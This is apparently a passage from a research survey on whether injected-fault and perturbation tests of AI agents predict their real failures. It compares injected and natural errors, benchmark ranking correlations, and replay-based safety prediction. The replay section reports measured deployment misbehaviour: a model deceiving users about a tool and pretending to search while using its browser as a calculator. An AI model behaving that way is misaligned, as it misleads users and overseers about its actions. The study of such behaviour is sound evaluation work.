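Showing convincingly that a perturbation test matches observed failures would require at least two results. First, models whose performance drops more under the perturbation should also make more of the corresponding errors in undisturbed runs, even when their overall ability is similar. If the perturbation is a false tool result, for example, the corresponding error would be misreading a correct one. Second, a change that reduces the performance drop should also reduce those errors.

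Researchers would also have to record what information was available to the agent. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs may contain the same injected fault and end the same way, although later tool results contradicted the false information in only one of them. If the agent ignored that contradiction, the run shows a weakness that could matter elsewhere, while the other run shows much less.

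*ProbeAgent* (2026) works in the other direction, starting from failures in benchmark tasks. It explains what went wrong, builds new tasks designed to trigger the same error, and runs the same agent on them. It collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 agent configurations and ten benchmarks, and grouped them into 536 descriptions of failure modes. If an error recurs in the new tasks, as the explanation predicted, that is better evidence for the explanation than an annotator's label. The same approach could produce perturbations that test whether agents misread tool outputs or break rules.

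### Injected and natural failures compared

*DataTrace* (2026) compared faults that researchers inserted into data-processing systems with faults from real incidents. The agents had to find the root cause, so the comparison covers faults that agents diagnose, not the agents' own failures.

| Model | Correct on injected faults | Correct on real faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
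| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |

The models ranked in the same order on the real and injected faults, but with only three models that would happen by chance one time in six. Their scores differed a great deal between the two sets. Almost all the real faults were logic mistakes that produced no error message, while the injected ones included many structural faults, some with visible errors. By the paper's measure, the two distributions of fault types did not overlap. The real set contains only ten incidents, too few to show which faults are typical, but the mismatch is a clear warning against assuming that injected faults have the same mix of types as natural ones.

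A test suite can take its categories from real failures and still not match those failures. *Aegis* (2025), a different paper from the *Aegis* study of improved environments, generated 9,533 runs with injected errors based on MAST's 14 failure modes. It argues that these errors are realistic because MAST came from natural traces. That supports the choice of categories, but a language model asked to withhold information may do so more obviously than an agent that leaves it out by mistake. The researchers also still choose how many examples each category has.

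The mix of injected and natural failures in a dataset can determine which diagnostic method looks best. In the dataset Xu and Gao used to compare judges on both kinds, 66.3% of the failures were injected. A classifier called Probe was the most accurate method, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would have ranked first if that share had been below 63.0%.

Part of the difference between injected and natural failures in this dataset comes from the tasks, because all the coding failures were injected and most of the other agent failures were natural. Among the 68 failures outside coding, the simple word-based classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate comparison on 468 failures of the same general kind. A classifier that used words located injected errors correctly 64.2% of the time, compared with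 44.6% for one that used only the structure of each step. Using words gave no advantage on natural errors (58.1% compared with 63.1%). Injected errors therefore do seem to have recognizable wording, even when the tasks are similar.

Improvement on injected errors can fail to carry over to a model's own errors, even when the two look alike. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted mistakes into multiplication exercises. The roughly 100,000 wrong steps included nearly all the mistakes that the model made on its own, often with high frequency, but training on them failed to teach the model to correct itself. The study involved arithmetic, not agents.

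### Do test scores predict results in use?

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that a benchmark should be judged by how well its rankings predict rankings elsewhere. They cite a 149-team competition in which agents handled industrial maintenance tasks. For planning, public and hidden-test rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams. For execution, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, with a plausible range from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking may have had no predictive value or been moderately useful.

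The hidden tests were still only tests, and they contained no deliberate perturbations. Patel and colleagues also propose checking whether rankings stay the same when requests are paraphrased, equipment is renamed, dates are shifted and irrelevant details are added, but they ran no new experiments. Even stable rankings would show only that results on one test predict results on another.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to compare predicted misbehaviour with misbehaviour in actual use. Before a new model's release, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved, for example by producing banned content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, they measured the same behaviours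 in real conversations.

A set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly is closer to a robustness suite than replayed ordinary conversations are, but it was worse at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less frequent. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations. Replaying conversations was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

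The replay's largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real system. Such differences are a serious problem for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return.

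One study made some progress on simulating tool use realistically, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the coding agent Codex. A language model simulated the tools' replies, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of earlier tool replies. Another model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, roughly what guessing would produce.

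Williams and colleagues studied misbehaviour rather than failed tasks, so their results don't show whether robustness scores predict failures in use, but their method could be adapted to test this. Because the simulated tools have access to the original conversation, they can reproduce a temporary outage that occurred in it. A replay of ordinary runs would therefore include time-outs and vague requests about as often as they occurred in real use, and the number of failures in the replay would estimate N × q × f without measuring q and f separately.
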